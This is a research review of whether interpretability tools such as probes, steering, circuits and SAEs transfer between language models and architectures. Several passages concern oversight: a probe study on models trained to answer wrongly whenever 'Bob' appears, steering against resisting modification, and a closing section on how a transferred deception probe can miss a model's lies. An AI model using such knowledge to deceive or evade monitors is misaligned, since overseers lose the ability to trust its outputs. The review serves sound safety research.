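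The same task shows how a search by attention pattern can go wrong. Xu selected the five heads in Pythia that seemed to attend most to the correct city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so they had been interfering with the task. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the text, as many heads do when no other token is relevant. Xu then excluded heads of this kind, and removing the next five lowered accuracy by 16 points, so those heads supported the task. In OLMo, the same exclusion ruled out several heads the model needed, and removing the replacements had almost no effect. Xu recommends removing the selected heads one by one to find out which help and which interfere.

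The study used only one trained copy of each model, so it can't show whether Pythia would still depend on previous-token heads if trained from another random seed. In an earlier experiment with small models, Xu found that the specific induction heads changed with the seed. Xu left out GPT-2 small because it ranked the correct name higher on only 57% of the prompts. Other researchers have found that it does IOI well enough to study, which suggests that the wording of the prompts matters.

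### Induction heads in different model families

Induction heads are probably the best evidence that attention heads play the same roles in different models. Researchers can find them in any transformer with the same test. They give the model a series of random tokens followed by the same series again, then score each head by how closely its attention matches the ideal pattern, in which each repeated token attends to the token that followed its first occurrence.

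Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, used this test on three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, then had the models continue sequences in which the right next token depended on context. For instance, the token after "c" might be "a" in one repeated pattern and "b" in another. Removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to guessing and badly hurt the largest model's performance, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. Saanum and colleagues report reproducing their results in models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

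Heads that pass the test can still behave differently. Saanum and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text about visiting San Antonio and San Francisco, in which the context made clear that "Antonio" should follow the next "San". An induction head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in layer 2 attended to both about equally. The later head seems to depend on other heads that carry information about the context. When they removed one such head in layer 13, an induction head in layer 14 still attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but almost never to those from the right context.

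In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits during the training of Pythia models of several sizes. They found that a role could move from one attention head to another while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

### One algorithm for learning from examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) presents the most detailed case for a shared algorithm. It examines how models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then end with a new complaint. The model can't have memorized these labels, so it has to infer the answer, "bar", from the examples.

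In Gao and Gao's account, each label in the prompt works like an entry in a lookup table. The residual stream at the label's position already encodes which label it is. About twenty heads in the middle layers add the class of the sentence before the label, such as "complaint". At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match. Another group, which Gao and Gao call brakes, suppresses the most recent label so that the model doesn't simply repeat it.

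To test this, Gao and Gao made pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied activations from one to the other. If the account is right, swapping the two labels throughout a prompt should affect the answer through the values at the label positions, which the heads copy, while replacing a complaint with a compliment should affect it through the keys, which the heads match. Both predictions held in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

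Gao and Gao count a step as replicated if the same intervention changes the result in the same direction in another model, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and if the matching control has no clear effect. The effects don't have to be the same size, and they differed by up to a factor of three. By this standard, the main steps replicated in all three models.

Some parts of Gao and Gao's account follow from how attention works. For example, a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend somewhere even when nothing is relevant. Gao and Gao would consider their account falsified if another transformer did the task without these parts. But this is a weak test of whether models *learn* the same algorithm, since any transformer that does the task should have them. The parts that training could have arranged differently are more informative, and the three models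 do differ in those.

One such part is a signal to the readers that indicates whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice. Without it, the readers mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. When no label repeated, Qwen answered with one of the labels on only 10% of prompts, but Llama did so on 67%, so the signal controls the readers much less in Llama. Gao and Gao traced the signal to a set of early heads that detect repeated tokens. Removing these heads changed the signal in all three models, but changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen.

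Tools that test one head at a time can miss the brakes. Such a test finds 24 in Qwen but would find none in Llama, where none of the 288 heads tested changed the result by more than 0.12 nats (a unit of log-probability). But when Gao and Gao removed Llama's 24 most likely candidates together, the correct label's lead rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

A head's score on an induction test also doesn't establish whether it will help or hinder on another task. In Llama, the heads that scored highest on a standard induction test suppressed the readers, and removing those induction heads raised the correct label's lead by about one nat. But Saanum and colleagues, whose replication included the same Llama model, found that induction heads were essential for continuing repeated patterns.

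Gao and Gao repeated the analysis on four Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found readers, brakes and the repetition signal in all of them. Unexpectedly, the 4B and 8B models, which both have 36 layers, had their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes at the same positions. The two smaller models, which both have 28 layers, also shared their two strongest brakes and nine reader positions. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the cause of these matches is the starting weights, the order of the training data or something about the task.

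Components also carried over from the 4B base model to its chat version. Gao and Gao identified 189 heads in the base model, then left only those heads and some late MLPs active at the end of the prompt in the chat model. When the labels were ordinary words, the chat model kept 79% of the part of its preference that came from the examples. With a random set of 189 heads instead, it kept none.

### Different depths for the same role

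Even when two models have the same roles, a tool aimed at a fixed layer may miss them. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) used prompts with rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" to study which layers represent whether the condition is true and which represent the word to output.

They reversed the rule in a second prompt, so that a number above 5 now gives "cat". They then copied the activation at the last token from the second prompt into the first, one layer at a time. If a layer encodes only that the condition is true, the first prompt should still produce "dog", but if it encodes the word itself, the answer should change to "cat".

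In all three models tested, the middle layers represented whether the condition was true, and later layers represented the output word. The condition was clearest in layers 21–22 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B, 27–28 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and 23–27 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The result met the study's criteria in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. But the tools for controlling the output word were much less reusable. In each model, a set of directions fitted to switch between "dog" and "cat" worked almost perfectly on that pair but failed on a new pair of words in the same model.

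The gap in depth can be much larger. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports. For each concept, Wilam ran prompts that used it in varied ways and recorded which units in the MLP outputs were active every time. Wilam then excluded units that were also active when the same keyword appeared outside its normal role, such as in a comment. For example, if 200 units respond to every real `for` loop and 150 of them also respond to the word "for" in a comment, the remaining 50, or 25%, are specific to the concept.

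Concepts with the most specific units in Qwen also tended to have the most in DeepSeek. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But these units made up the largest share in layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen, about two thirds of the way through the model, and in layers 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek, about one fifth of the way through.

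Wilam concludes that circuits have the same content across models but different locations. The evidence for shared circuits is somewhat weaker than this suggests. According to Wilam, a concept's score depends heavily on how ambiguous its keyword is. Ambiguity is a property of the programming language, so two models could rank concepts similarly even if their circuits worked differently. The location may also depend on the measurement. Wilam used the same threshold for every model and layer, counting a unit as active if its absolute value exceeded 0.5, so differences in the typical size of activations could change which layers the measure peaks in. Linear probes distinguished real uses of Python keywords from other appearances with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information isn't confined to the layers where the measure peaks.

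Wilam tested whether the units affect predictions, but only in Qwen and only for Python. Of seven concepts, four passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed. Nobody has run the same test on DeepSeek, so we don't know whether its early units have the same effect.

### How many heads a circuit needs

Circuits that do the same job can also differ in how concentrated they are. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this depends more on the type of attention than on model size. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, removing heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until each model had lost 80% of its performance.

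| Model | IOI | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The figures for recalling facts use only facts that every model in the family knew. Pythia-160M could not do the induction task in the first place.)

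If these results hold up, a tool that removes single heads will give much clearer answers on Qwen2.5 than on Pythia. But "one head" may not mean the same thing in both families, because removing one shared set of keys and values in these Qwen models affects six or seven heads and so can do more damage. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest Qwen model, which loses its facts after one removal according to the table but after eight according to the text.

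The single crucial head may not belong to a circuit for the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head was in the first layer for both IOI and recalling facts. First-layer heads do basic processing of the input, and Xu found that removing five random heads from OLMo's first layer cut accuracy on one task by an average of 57.5 points. Venkatesh's reported controls removed heads from other layers, so they can't rule out this kind of general damage.

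The in-context learning circuit is also a partial counterexample. Heads in Qwen3-4B share keys and values in groups of four, yet Gao and Gao found about ninety readers, none of which directly contributed more than 0.2 nats to the answer. Information about the labels' identities was more concentrated, with three of the 72 groups examined carrying about half of it. Sharing keys and values may therefore concentrate some steps of a computation without reducing the whole circuit to one head.

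### Different tasks with nearly the same circuit

Comparisons between models assume that a circuit describes how one model does one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests this assumption on five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. It examines whether a circuit is consistent (the same parts matter from one example to the next) and specific (other tasks depend on different parts).

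One study used the gradient-based method EAP-IG to find the top 10% of attention heads and MLPs for each of 1,000 examples of a task. It defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half the examples. These circuits were consistent, typically covering 89% of the parts selected for a single example. But they were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

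The circuits for different tasks were largely the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Finding many MLPs in two models' circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) is poor evidence that the models do IOI in the same way, since their circuits for addition might look just as similar.

Li and Subramani got the opposite result when they selected individual MLP neurons. Removing a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage than removing another task's, so these circuits were much more task-specific. However, each circuit typically covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single example. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. Researchers can therefore get different answers about whether two tasks share a circuit depending on whether they select larger or smaller parts of the model.

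The choice of method matters even more. When Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with another attribution method on the same task and model, only 23% of the heads and MLPs in either circuit were in both. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, overlapped by 56%. If researchers study one model with EAP-IG and another with a different method, the difference in method alone could make the circuits look unrelated.

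### One task with several circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that a circuit can fail in the same model when the task's wording changes. They wrote variants of four tasks. For IOI, some variants had three people instead of two, and others used letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it reproduced the model's behaviour on another variant about as well as that variant's own circuit did. The table combines the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

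| Task | Pairs of variants | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform, transferred every time. Circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) transferred in both directions for only 3 of 21 pairs.

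Circuits can transfer in only one direction even when a model uses related methods for both tasks. In Llama, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the reverse failed. The simplest explanation is that the longer sums need everything the shorter ones do and something more. Circuits can still transfer poorly between similar questions. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

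A circuit can also combine two methods and still score well. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about objects in boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama. It reproduced 92% of the model's behaviour on addition and 70% on the boxes, about as well as separate circuits for each task. Each separate circuit worked poorly on the other task, and all but 2% of the mixed circuit's connections were in at least one of them. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model uses one method for the whole dataset.

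Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random.

These results make it harder to tell why a circuit fails in a new model. An IOI circuit found in Llama might not work in Qwen because the two models do the task differently, but the circuit might also have failed in Llama if the sentences had mentioned a third person.

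## Is it the shared architecture that makes tools transfer?

Shared architecture explains only part of why tools transfer. Many interpretability procedures also work on language models without attention layers, as long as they have a residual stream. When a small transformer and a small recurrent model were trained on the same text, their features matched almost as well as those of two transformers. Similar training therefore seems to matter more than identical layers, though few experiments have separated the two.

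### What each explanation predicts

When a tool transfers between two ordinary language models, it is hard to tell why, because such models have so much in common. The eleven models in the study by Armstrong and colleagues are all transformers trained to predict text, much of it probably from the same websites. At least three explanations would fit the results.

Tools might transfer because of the shared architecture, if attention and MLP layers push any network that contains them towards similar activations. The cause might instead be the training data and objective, if models that learn to predict similar text come to represent the same things in it. Or it might be the structure of the task, if some problems have so few good solutions that any network that solves them ends up with a similar one.

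| Cause of transfer | New architecture, same data | Same architecture, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transfer fails | Transfer still works |
| Data and objective | Transfer still works | Transfer gets worse as the data diverge |
| Structure of the task | Transfer works if the new model can do the task | Transfer works if the new data teach the same task |

More than one of these could be true, and the answer could differ between reusing a procedure and reusing a fitted tool.

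### Transformer tools on recurrent models

A recurrent model processes text one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, called its state. In Mamba, a recurrent architecture from 2023, each layer updates its state h at token i as follows:

hᵢ = F(cᵢ) ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + G(cᵢ)

Here c combines the current token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it, F determines how much of the old state to keep, and G determines what to add. The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The layer then adds its output to a residual stream, as a transformer layer does. RWKV, another recurrent architecture, also has a state and a residual stream.

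In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three procedures developed for transformers on recurrent models. They fitted every tool anew in each model, so their results are about reusing procedures rather than fitted tools. For the closest comparison, they paired a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset.

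Steering worked on both Mamba and BTLM, but not strongly. The steering directions targeted seven behaviours, such as hallucination and resisting changes to the model. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and neither model responded much to the directions for sycophancy or refusal.

Probes worked about as well on Mamba as on BTLM, a transformer. Paulo and colleagues trained both models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted probes for the correct answer on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". A difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, so both models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one.

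The tuned lens, which fits a map for each layer to decode that layer's prediction of the next token, beat the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV, as it does in transformers. Paulo and colleagues point out that the method depends on only one part of the transformer's design, the residual stream, where each layer processes a normalized copy of the stream and adds its result back. Some image classifiers share this part. If "shared architecture" means only a residual stream, it does help procedures transfer, but the term then covers far more than transformers.

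The researchers could also steer the model in a new way, by adding a direction to its state. Adding a direction to both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than adding one to the residual stream alone.

Paulo and colleagues did not test circuit methods, which a change of architecture should affect more. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) argues that recurrent models like Mamba lack the transformer's rich set of tools, because information passes between tokens through a hidden state and there are no attention weights to inspect. The objection is fair for tools that read attention patterns, but the results on probes and steering show that it doesn't apply to every tool.

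### The same features in Mamba and a transformer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, came closer to changing only the architecture by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model that had the same tokenizer and training dataset. They trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on each layer of both models, then ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

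A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how well features match when the architecture stays the same. So the researchers repeated the search in a second Pythia model, trained with a different random seed, and in a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia.

| Pythia's features compared with features from | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
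| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Switching to Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with switching to another seed. For more than 60% of the features, the difference was close to zero. Features also appeared in the same order. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Repeating the experiment with RWKV led to the same conclusion. Comparing single neurons instead of SAE features showed almost no similarity.

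This is the best evidence against architecture as the main cause, but it has limits. Each feature's best match came from about 590,000 features in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia, which gives Mamba a small advantage. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those active on a single word or punctuation mark, while complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the difference in architecture doesn't explain their weaker matches, but a feature for something like deception would probably be complex and so might match less well too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs capture only some of a model's features, and the ones they miss might differ more.

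Wang and colleagues then examined how Mamba, which has no attention heads, continues a repeated sequence, "A B ... A". They replaced the states of one layer at a time and found that layer 17 mattered most. Its convolution, the step that combines neighbouring tokens, joins information about A and B and writes it into the state. When A comes up again, the model uses the state to retrieve B. They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, although they compared the circuits by hand and did not measure their similarity.

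One difference is that a transformer stores the information that "A came before B" at B's position, whereas Mamba writes it into the state one token later. Wang and colleagues call this "off-by-one" and could not explain why Mamba doesn't write the information immediately, which it could do. In the sequence "cat sat on", a researcher who replaced the input to the state at "sat" would miss the information that "cat" came before "sat", which Mamba stores at "on". The finding that models use induction carries over, but a test that targets the transformer's token position would need adjusting for Mamba.

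### Models with both attention and recurrence

Hybrid models replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, so researchers can study both mechanisms in the same network. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) applies one patching test to twelve models, including both hybrids and ordinary transformers. The test uses questions that need two steps. For example, to work out where the ball is from "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", a model first has to identify Alice as the owner.

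To see how a model arrives at the answer "garden", researchers copied the activation at the last token from one story into another. In the first story, Alice has the ball, and line 14 places her in the office. In the second story, Alice is in the garden, and line 14 places Bob in the kitchen. If the copied activation contains the finished answer, the model should favour "office". If it contains only "Alice", the model should look her up in the new story and favour "garden". If it contains a pointer to line 14, the model should favour "kitchen".

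In every model, an attention layer made most of the change from the name to the answer. Before that layer, the activation mainly contained the name. Nemotron-H, a hybrid, has only four attention layers among the 28 that move information between tokens, but those four accounted for 95% of the change. The recurrent layers carried the name forward until an attention layer could use it.

The patching procedure therefore transferred across architectures, and so did the finding that attention does most of this lookup. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) had hypothesized that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention, but Kale and colleagues found exceptions when they wrote a different fact into the memory of recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither the architecture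 nor the training predicted which hybrids would behave this way, so a researcher could not tell from even a detailed description of a hybrid's layers whether monitoring its attention is enough.

Attention and recurrence can also store different kinds of information. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 process a text and then kept only the attention layers' stored keys and values, or only the recurrent state. With attention alone, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact items, while with the recurrent state alone they retrieved none. The models kept the output language 70–80% of the time with the recurrent state alone, but 1% of the time with attention alone. When the researchers combined the attention memory from one text with the recurrent state from another,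 the answer took its content from the first text and its language from the second.

The score of zero for recurrent retrieval doesn't necessarily contradict the exceptions in the patching study, because slightly changing the probability of an answer while the rest of the model works normally is much easier than retrieving the answer with no attention memory. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) also found that attention in Qwen3.5 contributes more to answering questions from a text, while recurrence contributes more to predicting ordinary text. A tool that inspects only the attention layers of such a model could track the facts it retrieves but miss a persona instruction, which Afendulev and colleagues also found in the recurrent state.

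### Similar layers, different training

The reverse test keeps the architecture and changes the data or the objective. Diffusion language models come close to this. A masked diffusion model starts with a response made of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, instead of predicting the next token. The network is usually still a transformer, but every position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

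SAEs work on these models, but the training procedure has to change. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained SAEs on four diffusion models and had to sample activations at many stages of filling in the blanks, because the activations depend on what share of the text is still blank. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained one kind of SAE on blank positions and another on visible ones.

Fitted tools are less likely to transfer. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found a direction that controls refusal in diffusion models, but it did not reliably transfer to Llama 3, which predicts one token at a time. They interpret this as evidence that the representation depends on the architecture. This evidence is weak because they did not fit a map between the models, and copied directions usually fail even between two ordinary transformers. The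 models also have different training objectives, which could equally explain the failure.

Older work on image networks isolated the effect of training data more cleanly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi that used a fitted map to join part of a network trained on photos of objects to part of one trained on photos of places. The combined network still performed well, especially when the join was in an early layer, so the two networks had evidently learned compatible representations from different photos. In language models, Xu's comparison of Pythia and OLMo gives less support to architecture as a cause, since the two transformers relied most on different types of attention head. However, the models differed in their random seeds as well as their data, so the data may not explain this difference.

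### Convergence on a model of the world

Huh and colleagues offer an explanation of transfer that doesn't depend on architecture. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that neural networks with different architectures, data and objectives are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. A photo of a red ball and the caption "a red ball" are both records of the same ball. A vision model and a language model that each learn enough about such records should therefore come to treat the same things as similar. (The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.)

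"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why better models should converge on similar representations. A representation that supports many tasks has to satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations will work. Larger models can also represent more functions, so two of them are more likely to both learn the best representation. Finally, neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which further narrows the range of representations they are likely to learn.

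Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model and calculate the fraction that appears on both lists. If the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are "wolf", "fox" and "cat" in one model and "wolf", "fox" and "horse" in another, the overlap is 2/3. The final score is the average over all inputs.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike in which images they placed close together. On Wikipedia images and their captions, language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely. These results are hard to explain by architecture alone, and they fit Bakker and Louizos's finding that probes transferred worst to the models that answered the fewest questions correctly.

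The hypothesis has critics. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the appeal to an underlying reality unmotivated. This dispute matters little in practice, since reusing a probe requires only the alignment. A more practical criticism is that the usual similarity scores are unreliable.

### What CKA measures

The best-known score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. To calculate it, researchers run n inputs through two models and put the activations into tables X and Y, with one row per input, then subtract the average of each column:

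CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one model's activations are a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other's, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y. The two models can have different widths.

A low CKA doesn't mean a fitted map will fail. Suppose four inputs have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one model, and the other model is identical except that it triples the first number. A linear map can undo this exactly, so every probe would transfer, but CKA is only 0.78.

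A high CKA doesn't guarantee that a tool will transfer, either. Suppose one model's activations on four inputs are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a second model's activations contain only the first number of each pair. CKA is 0.99, but a probe that uses the second number can't work on the second model. CKA gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and a safety-relevant property may vary very little on ordinary text.

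CKA can also be high for unrelated models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that its chance level grows with the ratio of the model's width to the number of inputs. For unrelated activations from n inputs, spread evenly over d dimensions, the chance level is roughly d/(n + d). With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.84 for 800 inputs and 0.95 for 200. Real activations are concentrated in fewer directions, so the chance level is usually lower. Armstrong and colleagues, for instance, measured only 0.01 after shuffling their prompts. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width and is about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs.

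Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which inflates the result further. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and any pair could score high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by repeatedly shuffling one model's inputs and redoing the whole calculation each time, including the choice of the best layers. They then rescale the score so that the level exceeded by only 5% of the shuffled results becomes zero. If that level is 0.8, for example, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

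They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those inputs are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that convergence is limited to neighbours. It reports that with other measures, the relations between inputs still converge after correction, both locally and across the whole dataset.

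Agreement about neighbours may not be enough for tools to transfer. A linear map has to preserve directions, and two models can agree on every input's neighbours even when a straight line in one corresponds to a curve in the other. But Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models, and two language models probably share more than neighbours, since maps between them can transfer directions that change behaviour.

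### Sixteen models that agree on inputs more than on answers

Usama and Chang (2026) argue in *Convergence Without Understanding* that similar representations don't imply similar reasoning. They gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of their comparisons use the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. They recorded activations at the last token before the answer and calculated CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap.

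| Comparison | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that 0–4 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that 10–14 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 | not given |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 | not given |
| Untrained networks | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed. The two groups contain 201 and 224 problems, so sample size can't explain the gap. Neighbour overlap shows the same pattern, so the known weaknesses of CKA can't explain it either. In maths, however, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. That would make the similarity an effect of task structure, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation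 after seeing the result.

They also propose a mechanism for the general pattern. Six models spread their attention over more tokens on harder problems, which could average away the differences between models. The correlations were moderate, between 0.41 and 0.48 in absolute value, and nobody has tested whether spreading attention out makes the models more alike.

The drop in CKA from 0.875 to 0.274 is the most important result for verification, but also the least certain. Usama and Chang located the decision at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They conclude that findings about how models process input should transfer, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. But the same paper reports an average CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, and deep layers should score low if the models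 diverge after the decision. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures or check the drop with nearest neighbours. Even if the drop is real, a CKA of 0.274 could come from uneven stretching of the representations, which a fitted map can correct.

Usama and Chang next trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used it to make the same prediction for another model. It was right 66% of the time, about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). The paper describes no map between models of different widths, so it isn't clear how they applied the probe across them. The probe might also have detected only the type of problem. If most models do worse at maths than science, a probe that merely detects maths would predict failures in all of them. Bakker and Louizos's anchor-based probes transferred much better, so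 66% is probably not the limit.

Researchers tested whether models use the shared information by removing the directions that the probe relied on and counting how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed. On the larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% changed. The larger test is more convincing, and it supports the modest claim that these particular directions have little effect on the answer. This isn't surprising for information about correctness, since a student may also know that a question is hard without using that knowledge to answer it. Other carried directions do change behaviour, so the result can't be generalised to all shared information.

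Removing single attention heads changed many more answers, up to 63% of them in one model. Usama and Chang report larger effects in models with ordinary attention than in those with grouped-query attention, and warn that findings may not transfer between the two. However, they list two Qwen2.5 models as having ordinary attention, while Venkatesh describes that family as using grouped-query attention. The comparison needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

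### Why untrained networks look alike

The comparison with untrained networks bears most directly on architecture, because networks with random weights have learned nothing from data. Their CKA was nevertheless 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. The 0.864 alone is weak evidence of similarity, because it is close to the chance level for wide, evenly spread activations on 800 inputs. But neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of only about 0.01, also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. The finding that training makes these networks less alike therefore still holds.

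Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture, but it could also come from the text. All the networks received the same 800 problems, and even a random network tends to give similar activations to texts that share many words. Two maths problems with similar wording would then be neighbours in every network. Comparing untrained transformers with untrained Mamba models could separate these explanations. If their neighbours overlapped just as much, the similarity would come from the text.

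Either way, similarity of this kind does little to help tools transfer. An untrained network has no representation of truth or refusal for a probe to detect, even if its activations closely resemble another network's. Training has to create the directions that verification tools detect, and it can do so in two models while making their activations less similar overall. Usama and Chang also cite 2025 research by Li, Vu and colleagues, which found that overlap in datasets and tasks makes representations more similar.

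## What has to be checked again when a tool moves to a new model?

Reusing a probe on a new model saves some of the work of building it but much less of the work of testing it. A researcher has to set the alarm threshold again and confirm, on examples from the new model, that the probe still detects what it should. Even a probe that passes this check can miss a behaviour that only the new model has.

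### When a probe raises no alarm

Suppose a team moves a deception probe from model A to model B, runs it on 10,000 of B's responses and gets no alarms. Model B may have been honest, or it may have lied and represented the lie in a way the probe doesn't detect. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives a score of 0.2 to both an honest response with the activation (0.2, 0) and a deceptive one with the activation (0.2, 3), because it ignores the second number. A probe that used that number would tell them apart.

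An alarm is easier to check, because someone can read the response that caused it. When there are no alarms, the team doesn't know which of the 10,000 responses to read.

The probes that Bakker and Louizos transferred to GPT-OSS-20B could not predict whether its maths solutions were correct, although probes trained on the model itself could. A team with only the transferred probe might have concluded that GPT-OSS-20B doesn't represent whether its solutions are correct. Testing the transferred probe on labelled solutions would reveal the failure, and training a new probe on the model would show that the information is there. Both checks require the labelling that the transfer was supposed to avoid.

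Labelled examples of some behaviours are hard to get because the new model rarely shows them. Bakker and Louizos also transferred their probes for unsafe responses to three newer models, which gave unsafe responses to only 1.0–4.8% of the BeaverTails prompts. The transferred probe's AUROC on GPT-OSS was 57.5 with a standard error of 12.6, so the probe could be useless or fairly good.

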